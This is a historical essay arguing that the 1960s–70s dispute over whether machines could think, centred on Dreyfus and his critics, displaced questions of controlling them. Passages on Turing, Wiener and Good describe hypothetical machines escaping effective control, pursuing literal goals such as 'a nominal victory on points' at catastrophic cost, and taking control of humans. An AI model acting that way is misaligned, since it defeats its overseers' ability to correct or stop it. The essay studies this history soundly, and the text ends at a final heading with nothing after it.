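# How the debate over whether machines could think displaced questions about controlling them

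## What is the difference between asking whether machines can think and whether they can be controlled?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, playing chess or understanding a sentence. Research under that name began in the United States in the mid-1950s, and in Britain Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh called the same work machine intelligence. Between 1965 and 1976, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician James Lighthill, among others, argued that the field's larger aims were impossible or hopelessly remote. Michie, John McCarthy, Seymour Papert and several colleagues defended it. The displacement claim is the historical thesis that this fight over whether intelligent machines were possible kept AI's founders from working on how anyone would control them.

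Testing that claim requires separating two questions. The feasibility question is whether people can make machines do what human intelligence does, and how soon. The control question is whether people could direct, correct or stop such machines if they built them. Different evidence bears on each. A failed translation program or a theorem about the limits of formal logic is evidence about feasibility but has little to do with control. The control question is also conditional, so a researcher can work on it without settling whether the machines will ever exist, much as an engineer can work out how a bridge would collapse before anyone has agreed to build it.

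Still, whether intelligent machines are possible affects how much reason anyone has to care about controlling them. If they are impossible, there will never be anything to control. If they are possible and near, the control question is pressing. If they are possible but distant, the question remains, but people can put it off. Postponement makes sense only if the control problem takes less time to solve than the machines take to arrive, and only if people will see the machines coming early enough to start. A forecast that the machines are distant does not by itself establish either condition.

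A machine might get out of control even if it were far less intelligent than a human, so proving that nobody can build a human-level machine would not rule out the danger. At least one of the people who raised the control question before 1965 thought this.

### Turing's two treatments

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, leaves out work that is only about whether AI is possible, citing Alan Turing's 1950 paper as an example. Most of that paper is about whether AI is possible, but one page is about whether machines can be controlled.

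Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Almost all the objections he anticipated and discussed concern feasibility: that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, that Gödel's theorem sets limits on machines which do not apply to people, that no machine could feel anything, and that no machine will ever be able to do some particular thing, such as tell right from wrong, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

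The second objection on Turing's list, which he called "Heads in the Sand", is that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. This argument draws a conclusion about feasibility from a fear about control. The inference is plainly bad, and Turing did not think it worth refuting; he suggested consolation instead. But he thought it affects most people who consider the matter. People like to believe that humans are necessarily superior, he wrote, because then they are in no danger of losing their "commanding position", and he expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly because they prize the power of thinking. He offered no evidence for this diagnosis, but if he was right, some of the passion in arguments about feasibility came from worry about control. He rejected the step from "dreadful" to "impossible" but did not ask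 whether the consequences would in fact be dreadful.

Turing (1951) took that up a year later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a British discussion group. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a schoolmaster, who would have one key for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to repeat the choices that had turned out well. Its choices would include a random element, but an experimenter could fix some choices in advance and so control the machine's development "to some extent". Turing then asked his audience to assume that such machines were a genuine possibility and consider the consequences. The control question properly takes this conditional form. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were mistaken because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. He thought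 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

The talk ends on that sentence. Turing had described a means of steering the machine only a few paragraphs earlier, but he did not ask whether the two keys would still work once the machine was more intelligent than its teacher. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and he put it within the next thousand years if it came at all. He held a version of the "possible but distant" view, which did not stop him from raising the subject in public but may partly explain why he gave it only a paragraph.

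### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that people could lose control of a machine even if it was no more intelligent than they were. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which began as a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959 and appeared in *Science* the following May, opens by rejecting the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers could step in at any time and change its policy. Wiener replied that a machine may work so fast that its makers understand what it is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to a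 driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) at IBM. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost, mobility and command of the board, adds up the score for each legal move, and picks the highest. The learning version also stopped from time to time to review past games, work out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and adopt them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines were markedly better than their programmer and had therefore escaped his "completely effective control".

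After checkers, Wiener turned to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared both cases to stories in which magic fulfills commands literally, such as that of the sorcerer's apprentice and his water-carrying broom. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt "had better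 be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

The article raises two separate difficulties, specifying the right purpose and noticing in time that the purpose was wrong. Wiener illustrated the second with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no report from them about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an operator who lacks the information he needs to know when to use it.

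Wiener named IBM but not the man the machine had beaten, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at the company. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives in shortened form, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also set. It cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that anyone who believes otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

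Samuel had thus responded to a warning about control with a claim about what machines are. This is a partial answer. Wiener had compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up running the life of his duller Roman master, and had written that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He had also cited Butler's fantasy of machines that dominate mankind. This language suggests a creature with interests of its own, and if machines have no will, the comparison with slavery fails in that respect.

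The rest of Wiener's warning still holds, because none of it requires a machine to have a will. The bottle factory has no desires. It keeps making bottles because its owner asked for as many as possible. The war machine sacrifices the country because someone defined victory as points. Samuel offered his remark about subsidiary intentions as a reassurance, but it is a good description of the mechanism that worried Wiener. A person states a goal, and the machine derives further steps from it by rule, including some the person never had in mind.

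The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that a machine does only what someone ordered, or that it does only what someone foresaw. Speakers on British radio had drawn this distinction nine years earlier. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) prints extracts from talks in which three computing pioneers took different views of a dictum of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman had reservations, because even a program of moderate length can be so involved that its own composer cannot predict the course of the calculation. Turing rejected it, saying that a machine certainly does only what we order, but that we do not necessarily know, when we give the orders, what their consequences will be. Samuel's principle is true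 on the first reading and false on the second. His own checkers program was among the better counterexamples to the second, because he wrote the rule by which it adjusted its weights but did not foresee the weights themselves.

A defender of Samuel could blame all this on careless programmers and say that the remedy is more care. Wiener would have agreed about the blame. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand, which he explained as essentially intellectual laziness in people. The two men differ over whether care beforehand is enough when nobody can intervene afterwards, and a machine's lack of a will has no bearing on that.

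Wiener denied that machines had a will before Samuel did. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quoted him as holding in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were not those of "an independent will" but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". At the time, Wiener meant the remark to be reassuring, but it shows that a person can consistently believe both that machines want nothing and that they are dangerous. Samuel attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, which is reasoning from "not feasible" to "no need to worry". He wrote that the later Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified", since the computer had done a great deal of good. That is a reasonable verdict on the machines of 1981, but it does not fix the argument of 1960.

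People could neglect the question of control even if they believed that intelligent machines were feasible. Samuel had built a learning machine and had no doubt that more would follow. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", setting aside the question of control because of his view of the nature of machines.

The public, meanwhile, had heard of the problem of controlling machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines, when the number of general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing had grown from seven to 7,500 in ten years. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

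### Good and the ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, connected the two questions more closely than anyone before him. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

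In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. If that is right, progress toward thinking machines would not be steady, and the time left to work on control may shrink quickly near the end. This is a reason not to be reassured by the view that such machines are possible but distant. However, the argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find, which the definition alone does not guarantee.

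In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. According to an extract in Gizmodo, writers who quote the sentence often drop its ending, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening line, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine soon, saw that it would be useful only if people could control it, and hoped that it would tell them how. This hope was circular, because people would need a docile machine before they had learned how to keep one docile. But Good had put the control question in print, as part of a technical argument about how to build the machine, in the same year that Dreyfus began attacking the idea that anyone could build one.

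### What the feasibility question turned on

The programs in dispute were mostly symbolic, meaning that they solve problems by manipulating symbols under explicit rules. A symbolic program for logic, for instance, stores axioms as strings of symbols, along with rules for turning one string into another, and searches for a chain of steps from the axioms to the theorem. A chess program searches through positions and legal moves in a similar way. Each program has a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps, and the difficulty is that there are far too many combinations of steps to try them all.

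In a chess position with about 30 legal moves, a program that looks six moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, has 30 first moves to consider, 30 replies to each, and so on, for a total of 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. In checkers, with about 7 legal moves per position, the same depth gives 7^6, or 117,649. A machine examining a thousand sequences a second would finish the checkers search in about two minutes and the chess search in a little over eight days. Looking two moves further would multiply the chess figure by 900. This exponential growth in the number of cases as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion, and Lighthill later made it central to his case against the field.

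The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets a program skip most of the possibilities. If a chess program roughly scores the 30 moves available at each turn and pursues only the 5 that look best, searching six moves deep means examining 5^6, or 15,625, sequences, which would take the same machine about 16 seconds. However, the winning move may be among the 25 that the program discarded. The number of sequences also keeps growing, though more slowly, and reaches 244 million at twelve moves deep. In practice, much of the feasibility question was whether programmers could find heuristics good enough to keep ahead of this growth, in chess and then in much less tidy problems.

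Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first symbolic programs, were among the people most confident that machines could think. In 1957 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Other informed people were more cautious. Wiener reported in 1960 that friends of his working on chess expected a machine of master strength in 10 to 25 years, and he declined to make a forecast himself. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the prediction. Nobody had made a similarly definite, dated claim about whether machines could be controlled. In 1965, two years before Simon and Newell's deadline, Dreyfus used their predictions against them.

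## What did Hubert Dreyfus argue in 1965?

Dreyfus came to the subject through his students. He taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. Dreyfus (2007) recalled in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that people from MIT's AI laboratory would come to his course on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and taunt him. They said that philosophers had sat in armchairs for over 2,000 years without understanding intelligence, and that the laboratory was now succeeding.

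Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, where Newell and Simon led a program of AI research. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. Dreyfus dated the invitation to 1963. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the paper based on it, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), came out in December 1965.

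RAND delayed Dreyfus's paper because people there disliked it. Brey writes that Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously and that RAND released it over their objections. The decision fell to Paul Armer, who headed RAND's computer science department for ten years, according to the Online Archive of California. Armer thought he had hired an impartial critic. He delayed the paper, then concluded that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to publish it. In the paper, Dreyfus quotes Armer's remark that, even if machine intelligence had an upper limit, nothing showed that existing machines were near it, and calls him optimistic.

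RAND released the paper in a series it reproduced as a courtesy to its staff, with a note that the views were the author's own. The paper became a best seller by RAND's standards, and *The New Yorker* ran a short item about it in June 1966. Researchers in the field were furious. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote in his preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) that the targets of these early criticisms had "simply shouted loud in response".

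### Early success and stagnation

Dreyfus began by criticizing other philosophers. Some assumed that robots would one day behave just like people, and asked whether we should then say that they think. Others insisted that no machine could love or make a moral choice. Dreyfus thought that both groups had believed the press and some AI researchers, and so assumed that machines could already do much simpler things, or almost could. He wrote that "the only question which can reasonably be discussed at present" was how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognize patterns. Taken strictly, this rule would also exclude any question about how to control intelligent machines if they were built.

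Dreyfus took his strongest evidence from chess. In 1955, Newell described the difficulties of programming the game and said that nobody could predict whether his suggested remedies would work. A year later, a group at Los Alamos had a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a more elaborate program that was "not yet fully debugged" but that they considered good in the opening. That same year they announced that they had written a program that plays chess, and Simon added that fulfilling his predictions would take only moderate extrapolation from existing programs. Dreyfus found that the program had played poorly in its few recorded games and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten it in 35 moves in its last official match, in October 1960.

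Its reputation survived these games. Wiener told a philosophy meeting in 1959 that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus blamed Wiener's statement on the claim about the opening. If Dreyfus was right, Wiener was overestimating what some machines could do in the same year that he warned scientists about losing control of them.

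Dreyfus accused Simon and his colleagues of saying nothing about the defeats. He also objected to a 1962 article in which Simon announced a program for "highly creative" chess endgames, with combinations as difficult as any in the history of the game. The program looked only at lines of play in which every move gives check, which removes most of the possibilities. By Dreyfus's own account, Simon mentioned this restriction but did not emphasize it. Dreyfus was therefore objecting to what Simon omitted or failed to emphasize, and did not show that Simon had said anything false about the endgame program. Papert spent a chapter of his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, defending Simon.

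Dreyfus found much the same history in problem solving. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Five years later, Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter had written a program that proved elementary theorems in geometry. He said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were still not doing so.

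Translation had cost the most, with five government agencies spending about $16 million over ten years after early success with automatic dictionaries. Oettinger, who produced the first such dictionary in 1954, now thought the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was "grim". In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to read hand-printed letters, but with few exceptions a human programmer had to specify the features to look for.

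Ten years is a short time in which to judge a science, and progress can slow for several reasons. Dreyfus asked whether the field was like an object approaching the speed of light, for which each gain is harder than the last, or like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who makes measurable progress until he gets to the top of the tree. To show that AI was like the climber, Dreyfus had to explain why programs had stalled where they did.

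### What people do that programs did not

Dreyfus argued that people avoid the searches in which programs get lost. Simon had published a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, and then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out". Simon supposed that the player had found the rook by a rapid unconscious search, guided by heuristics. Dreyfus thought the player had not searched for it, and that cues from the whole board, none of which he attended to, had made that part of it look interesting. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness, borrowing from the psychologist William James. An everyday example is noticing a clock's ticking only when it stops.

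Dreyfus argued that the chess player was not searching unconsciously. If such a search were fast and accurate, he reasoned, the player would have no reason to break off and start counting slowly and consciously. If it were poor, the player would gain nothing by doing the same thing consciously. This is clever, but it leaves out a third possibility. The player might have good reason to use both a quick, rough process that picks out a few promising places and a slow, exact one that checks them. Dreyfus in fact agreed that there were two processes. He needed to show that no digital program could carry out the rough one, and the chess player's remarks do not show that.

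The second thing Dreyfus found missing was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic problems, which first solved a simplified version using only the important operations and then filled in the rest. But they had sorted the twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves before the program ran. Dreyfus thought the insight lay in that sorting. This is a fair criticism of what they claimed for the program, though it leaves open whether someone could write a program that also did the sorting.

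People also tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and given up on it. When readers see "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box, they know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know how large toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and he called the idea of supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity as they need to. "Stand near me" might mean an inch away to a child in a crowd and a mile away to a physicist at Los Alamos, and the speaker doesn't have an exact distance in mind in either case.

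Pattern recognition requires all of these abilities together, so Dreyfus was not surprised that work on it had started late and stalled early. Someone who recognizes an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne sees that it resembles a typical one. He does not check it against a list of features that all Cézannes share, since there may be no such list.

An AI researcher could answer that, whatever people notice about their own thinking, the brain must work in small, definite steps, as a computer does. Dreyfus called this the associationist assumption and said its supporters argued in a circle. They adopted it as a working hypothesis, wrote programs based on it, excused the programs' differences from human subjects, and then cited the programs as growing evidence for the hypothesis. In one paper, Newell and Simon claimed a complete explanation of a subject's behavior "with five exceptions". Dreyfus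 asked what we would think of Galileo if his law of falling bodies had held for all but five objects.

### The racetrack

All this showed, at most, that there was no good reason to expect continued success. Dreyfus admitted that it set no limit on how closely clever heuristics might match human results. To establish a limit, he examined the information that a program has to work on, using the example of a bet on a horse.

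A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey. Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to these facts might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But other things can decide a race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey just had with the owner. Nobody can list all such factors in advance, because almost anything might matter.

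If the machine checks whether each possible factor is relevant, it will never place the bet, because each check takes time and there is always another factor to consider. If it stops after some number of factors, or ignores whole classes of them, it will finish, but it will eventually leave out the decisive fact and lose a bet that an intelligent person might have won.

Having the machine examine a few of the excluded factors at random, so that it rules nothing out for good, would not solve the problem at the racetrack. The machine would first need a list of the factors, or at least of the kinds of factor, to pick from, and no complete list exists. Newell had once suggested a similar method for chess, and Dreyfus accepted that it worked there, because the rules of chess determine every possible position.

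This problem differs from the combinatorial explosion in chess, where the number of cases is enormous but finite, so a faster computer or a better heuristic helps. Speed makes no difference in the racetrack example because the list of facts has no end. Dreyfus thought people escape the difficulty by holding this "infinity of facts" on the fringes of consciousness, where a fact can influence their judgment without being examined.

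The racetrack example works well against a program that checks factors one at a time, but it has two weaknesses as a proof about digital computers in general. First, people leave things out too. A bettor who has never heard about the jockey's quarrel does not have it on the fringe of his consciousness, and he loses his bet just as the machine does. Second, by Dreyfus's own account, a machine that stops checking early fails only sometimes. If most races depend on a few common factors, it could beat nearly everyone at the track without ever considering goldenrod. The example would show a real limit on machines only if people had access to an unlimited store of facts that no machine could share, and it is hard to see how a finite brain could hold one.

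Dreyfus argued that a program that plans how to solve a messy real-life problem must know which facts are essential. If it gets this knowledge from another program, that program needs the same sort of knowledge, and so on without end unless a human programmer steps in. Similarly, he argued that the meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the others, so a machine that has to settle every meaning exactly can never settle the first. He thought that people avoid the endless regress because they start from a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and avoid the circle of word meanings because they can leave those meanings partly open.

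### Which activities he thought computers could manage

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far each depends on these human abilities.

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal: explicit rules, and few enough cases to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers; reading a typed page | Programmable |
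| Complex formal: explicit rules, but too many cases to calculate | Chess, go; proofs in the harder parts of mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles; translating natural language; recognizing distorted patterns | Not programmable |

Dreyfus thought researchers had succeeded in the two programmable areas and wrongly assumed that the others posed the same kind of problem, only harder. The paper's title compares them to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and were so impressed that they spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold by similar methods. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had said that no evidence, argument or theorem ruled out reaching human intelligence. Dreyfus parodied the passage, pointing out that a fifteenth-century alchemist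 could have said the same about the philosopher's stone.

Dreyfus noted that people did eventually get gold from lead, after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then for nuclear physics. By this analogy, AI researchers had a reachable goal but were pursuing it at the wrong level.

### What he denied

Dreyfus left open the possibility of intelligent machines, but said that significant progress in the two harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. Because he accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, he concluded that people should in principle be able to build something that works the same way, perhaps with chemical solutions in place of switches. He also recommended research on machines that could process information globally and without first making it precise.

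Dreyfus allowed an exception even to his denial about digital computers. He granted that if physical equations describe the brain, a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate it by solving them. He thought this useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. He also objected that such a computer would process information about chemistry, not the information that the brain processes. That may matter to a psychologist who wants to know how people think, but it would matter much less to someone dealing with the machine, because a simulation that chose the same moves and gave the same answers as a person would behave intelligently whatever was going on inside it.

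Dreyfus later changed his view of where the limits lay. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that research on symbolic programs would fail. The intuition came from reading Heidegger, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein. He drew on Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein in the 1965 paper but did not name Heidegger. By 1992 he considered neural networks a much more plausible approach, even though they ran on ordinary digital computers, because they adjust themselves to examples instead of following rules about the world. He also wrote that nobody had proved even the symbolic approach impossible.

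The change matters because Dreyfus's 1965 argument conflated a type of machine with a way of programming it. Its best points, such as the racetrack and the hand-sorted logic operations, are about programs that work through explicit lists. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose, which Dreyfus had placed beyond their reach, so his claim about the machines was wrong. His claim that explicit rules and searches would not be enough has held up much better.

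### Danger and control

The paper contains nothing about people losing control of machines, or about machines harming anyone. Dreyfus writes about chess pieces being in "danger", and spends some pages on how hard it would be to define this for a program. He also warns of two "dangerous consequences", one of them with "even more disastrous consequences" than the other, but these are research mistakes that come from confusing his four areas, and the loss that concerned him was of time and money.

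Dreyfus came close to discussing social effects in two passages. Simon had predicted that machines would increasingly replace humans in solving ill-structured problems, and Dreyfus asked only how a machine could do so, not what would happen to the people. Later he quoted the logician Hao Wang's description of computers as "persistent, plodding slaves" and agreed that people could make good use of them. Wiener had used the comparison with slavery as a warning in *Science* five years earlier, but Dreyfus did not mention it. The only work by Wiener among the 43 items in his bibliography is a short piece on the brain and the machine.

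Dreyfus left out the question of control because RAND had asked him to evaluate a research program, and he had said at the start what he thought worth discussing. The question was still worth asking, since nothing he said ruled out machines like those in Wiener's examples of the bottle factory and the war game. In the short run, he wanted people and computers to work together, with a chess player picking the interesting part of the board and a machine counting out the moves. He did not discuss how the player would catch a mistake in calculations too long to follow. In the long run, he hoped for machines with the human abilities that digital computers lacked, but he did not discuss how anyone would direct them.

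Dreyfus connected the two questions twenty years later, in an interview for Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985). He complained that scientists misled people by predicting that computers would soon overtake human intelligence and that everyone would then "have to worry about how to control them". He treated worry about control as a by-product of exaggerated claims about feasibility, which is the kind of reasoning the displacement claim describes. But he said this in the 1980s, as the field's best-known critic, so it is poor evidence of what the field's founders were thinking in 1965.

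## How did Seymour Papert and other researchers answer Dreyfus?

On November 7, 1966, eleven months after Dreyfus's paper appeared, RAND held a symposium at which computer scientists discussed it, among other topics. In his 1972 book, reissued in 1992, Dreyfus quoted from the transcript, in which speakers called the paper "sinister", "dishonest", "hilariously funny" and an "incredible misrepresentation of history". He did not name the speakers, and he said RAND had released only an "expurgated" version. That word suggests that somebody took out worse insults, but the editing may have been routine. Gruenberger, in *The Tenth RAND Computing Symposium*, noted that everyone who attended the next meeting in the series had edited and corrected its transcript. If RAND did the same in 1966, the speakers could have removed these remarks but left them in.

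At the symposium, J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist then at IBM, defended Dreyfus's conclusion that researchers should work on cooperation between people and machines. Papert, a mathematician and second in command of MIT's robot project, replied: "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." He called it unprincipled to agree with even one of Dreyfus's conclusions, because, he said, Dreyfus's idea of coupling men with machines rested on a misunderstanding and only sounded sensible. This was a poor objection to Licklider, who could accept the conclusion without accepting Dreyfus's reasons for it. In this exchange, at least, the dispute over whether machines could think got in the way of discussing how people should work with them.

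Simon, who with Newell had opposed the paper's release, accused Dreyfus of playing politics and said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage".

At MIT the quarrel became personal. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, said he disagreed with Dreyfus's views but thought his own colleagues were behaving childishly. He made a point of eating lunch with Dreyfus where people could see them, to show that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being", and he said nobody else in the field did so. Both men were describing events from years before. Objections from AI researchers also helped delay Dreyfus's tenure. MIT eventually granted it, and in 1968 he left for Berkeley.

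The lunch story has recently regained popularity among people uneasy about AI. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, call it "true but more complicated" than the version now going around, in which Dreyfus is a lone prophet who was proved right. His colleagues' rudeness has no bearing on whether he was right. He had also been rude first, comparing them to alchemists and accusing Simon of keeping quiet about his own failures.

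### The game against Greenblatt's program

Dreyfus had emphasized that a ten-year-old beat a chess program in 1960, and *The New Yorker* had repeated the story. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, then wrote a much stronger program called MacHack. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and reported in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that he had the pleasure of seeing Dreyfus "very roundly trounced". SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game, and its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". A headline of the time recalled the ten-year-old's victory and added "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus".

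Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about 1965 and had predicted nothing. The full sentence supports him, since it begins with "Still" and ends with "the world championship is only two years away", a gibe at Simon's ten-year forecast. Dreyfus later complained that Alvin Toffler had repeated the misreading in *Future Shock*. Simon told Dreyfus that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and suggested that he start by recovering his sense of humor.

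Papert conceded that the phrase "no program can" was ambiguous, since it may mean that none does or that none possibly could. But Dreyfus had also made the larger claim that digital computers cannot behave intelligently. Papert asked whether, if one did so tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that this claim, too, had been true when he made it.

Papert then asked whether MacHack counted as one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had said would have to wait for a different kind of computer. If Dreyfus excluded it because it did not play like a champion, he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded, since many of them aimed only at ordinary human competence. If he counted it, he had been wrong about chess and had to explain why anyone should trust the same method of judgment on translation or vision.

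Dreyfus could reply that the program had made only a little more progress of the same limited kind. In his 1972 book he wrote that MacHack had won a few tournament games, had then lost every one for two years, and was at best a "class C amateur". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, though chess programs did later reach championship level. MacHack's single win over Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, proved little. Some of his opponents claimed far more than the results supported. According to Dreyfus, Michie wrote in October 1968 that machines could already play "at championship level".

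### Papert's draft

Papert's long answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, is a draft MIT memo from January 1968. It is marked "not for distribution" more than once, and its table of contents lists three appendices, on infinity, chess and brains, as still to come. The memo went into MIT's online repository in October 2004. Papert might have softened some of the insults before publishing it, so it is fairer to judge him on the arguments.

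Papert divided Dreyfus's case into three claims: that computers have some limit, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs had already achieved. He thought the first claim was useless to researchers unless somebody said where the limit was. Computers cannot decide every question in formal logic, for example, but neither can people. The important claim was the third, which Dreyfus supported mainly by arguing that the field had stagnated.

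Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology published in 1963, and that Dreyfus ignored work by people who lived within ten miles of him. One robot took minutes to pick up a block, which Dreyfus thought a bad sign for any machine meant to play ping-pong. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program. He said they had since cut the time by a factor of ten and the same robot had caught a ball, and added that he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke. Papert also thought Dreyfus mistook the field's maturity for failure. He compared it to aviation, whose first pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, while later engineers each worked on a small part of the problem and might not be able to fly.

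The facts about the robot are a good answer to Dreyfus, but the comparison with aviation is weaker. Any field that has stopped producing impressive results can say it has moved on to fundamentals, as alchemists could have. Some researchers later accepted part of Dreyfus's description. Dreyfus quoted Terry Winograd, who wrote a celebrated language program at MIT, as agreeing that AI was in some ways like medieval alchemy. Winograd thought the comparison did the field some credit, though, because alchemists had gathered the data for chemistry.

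### Arguments from what one cannot imagine

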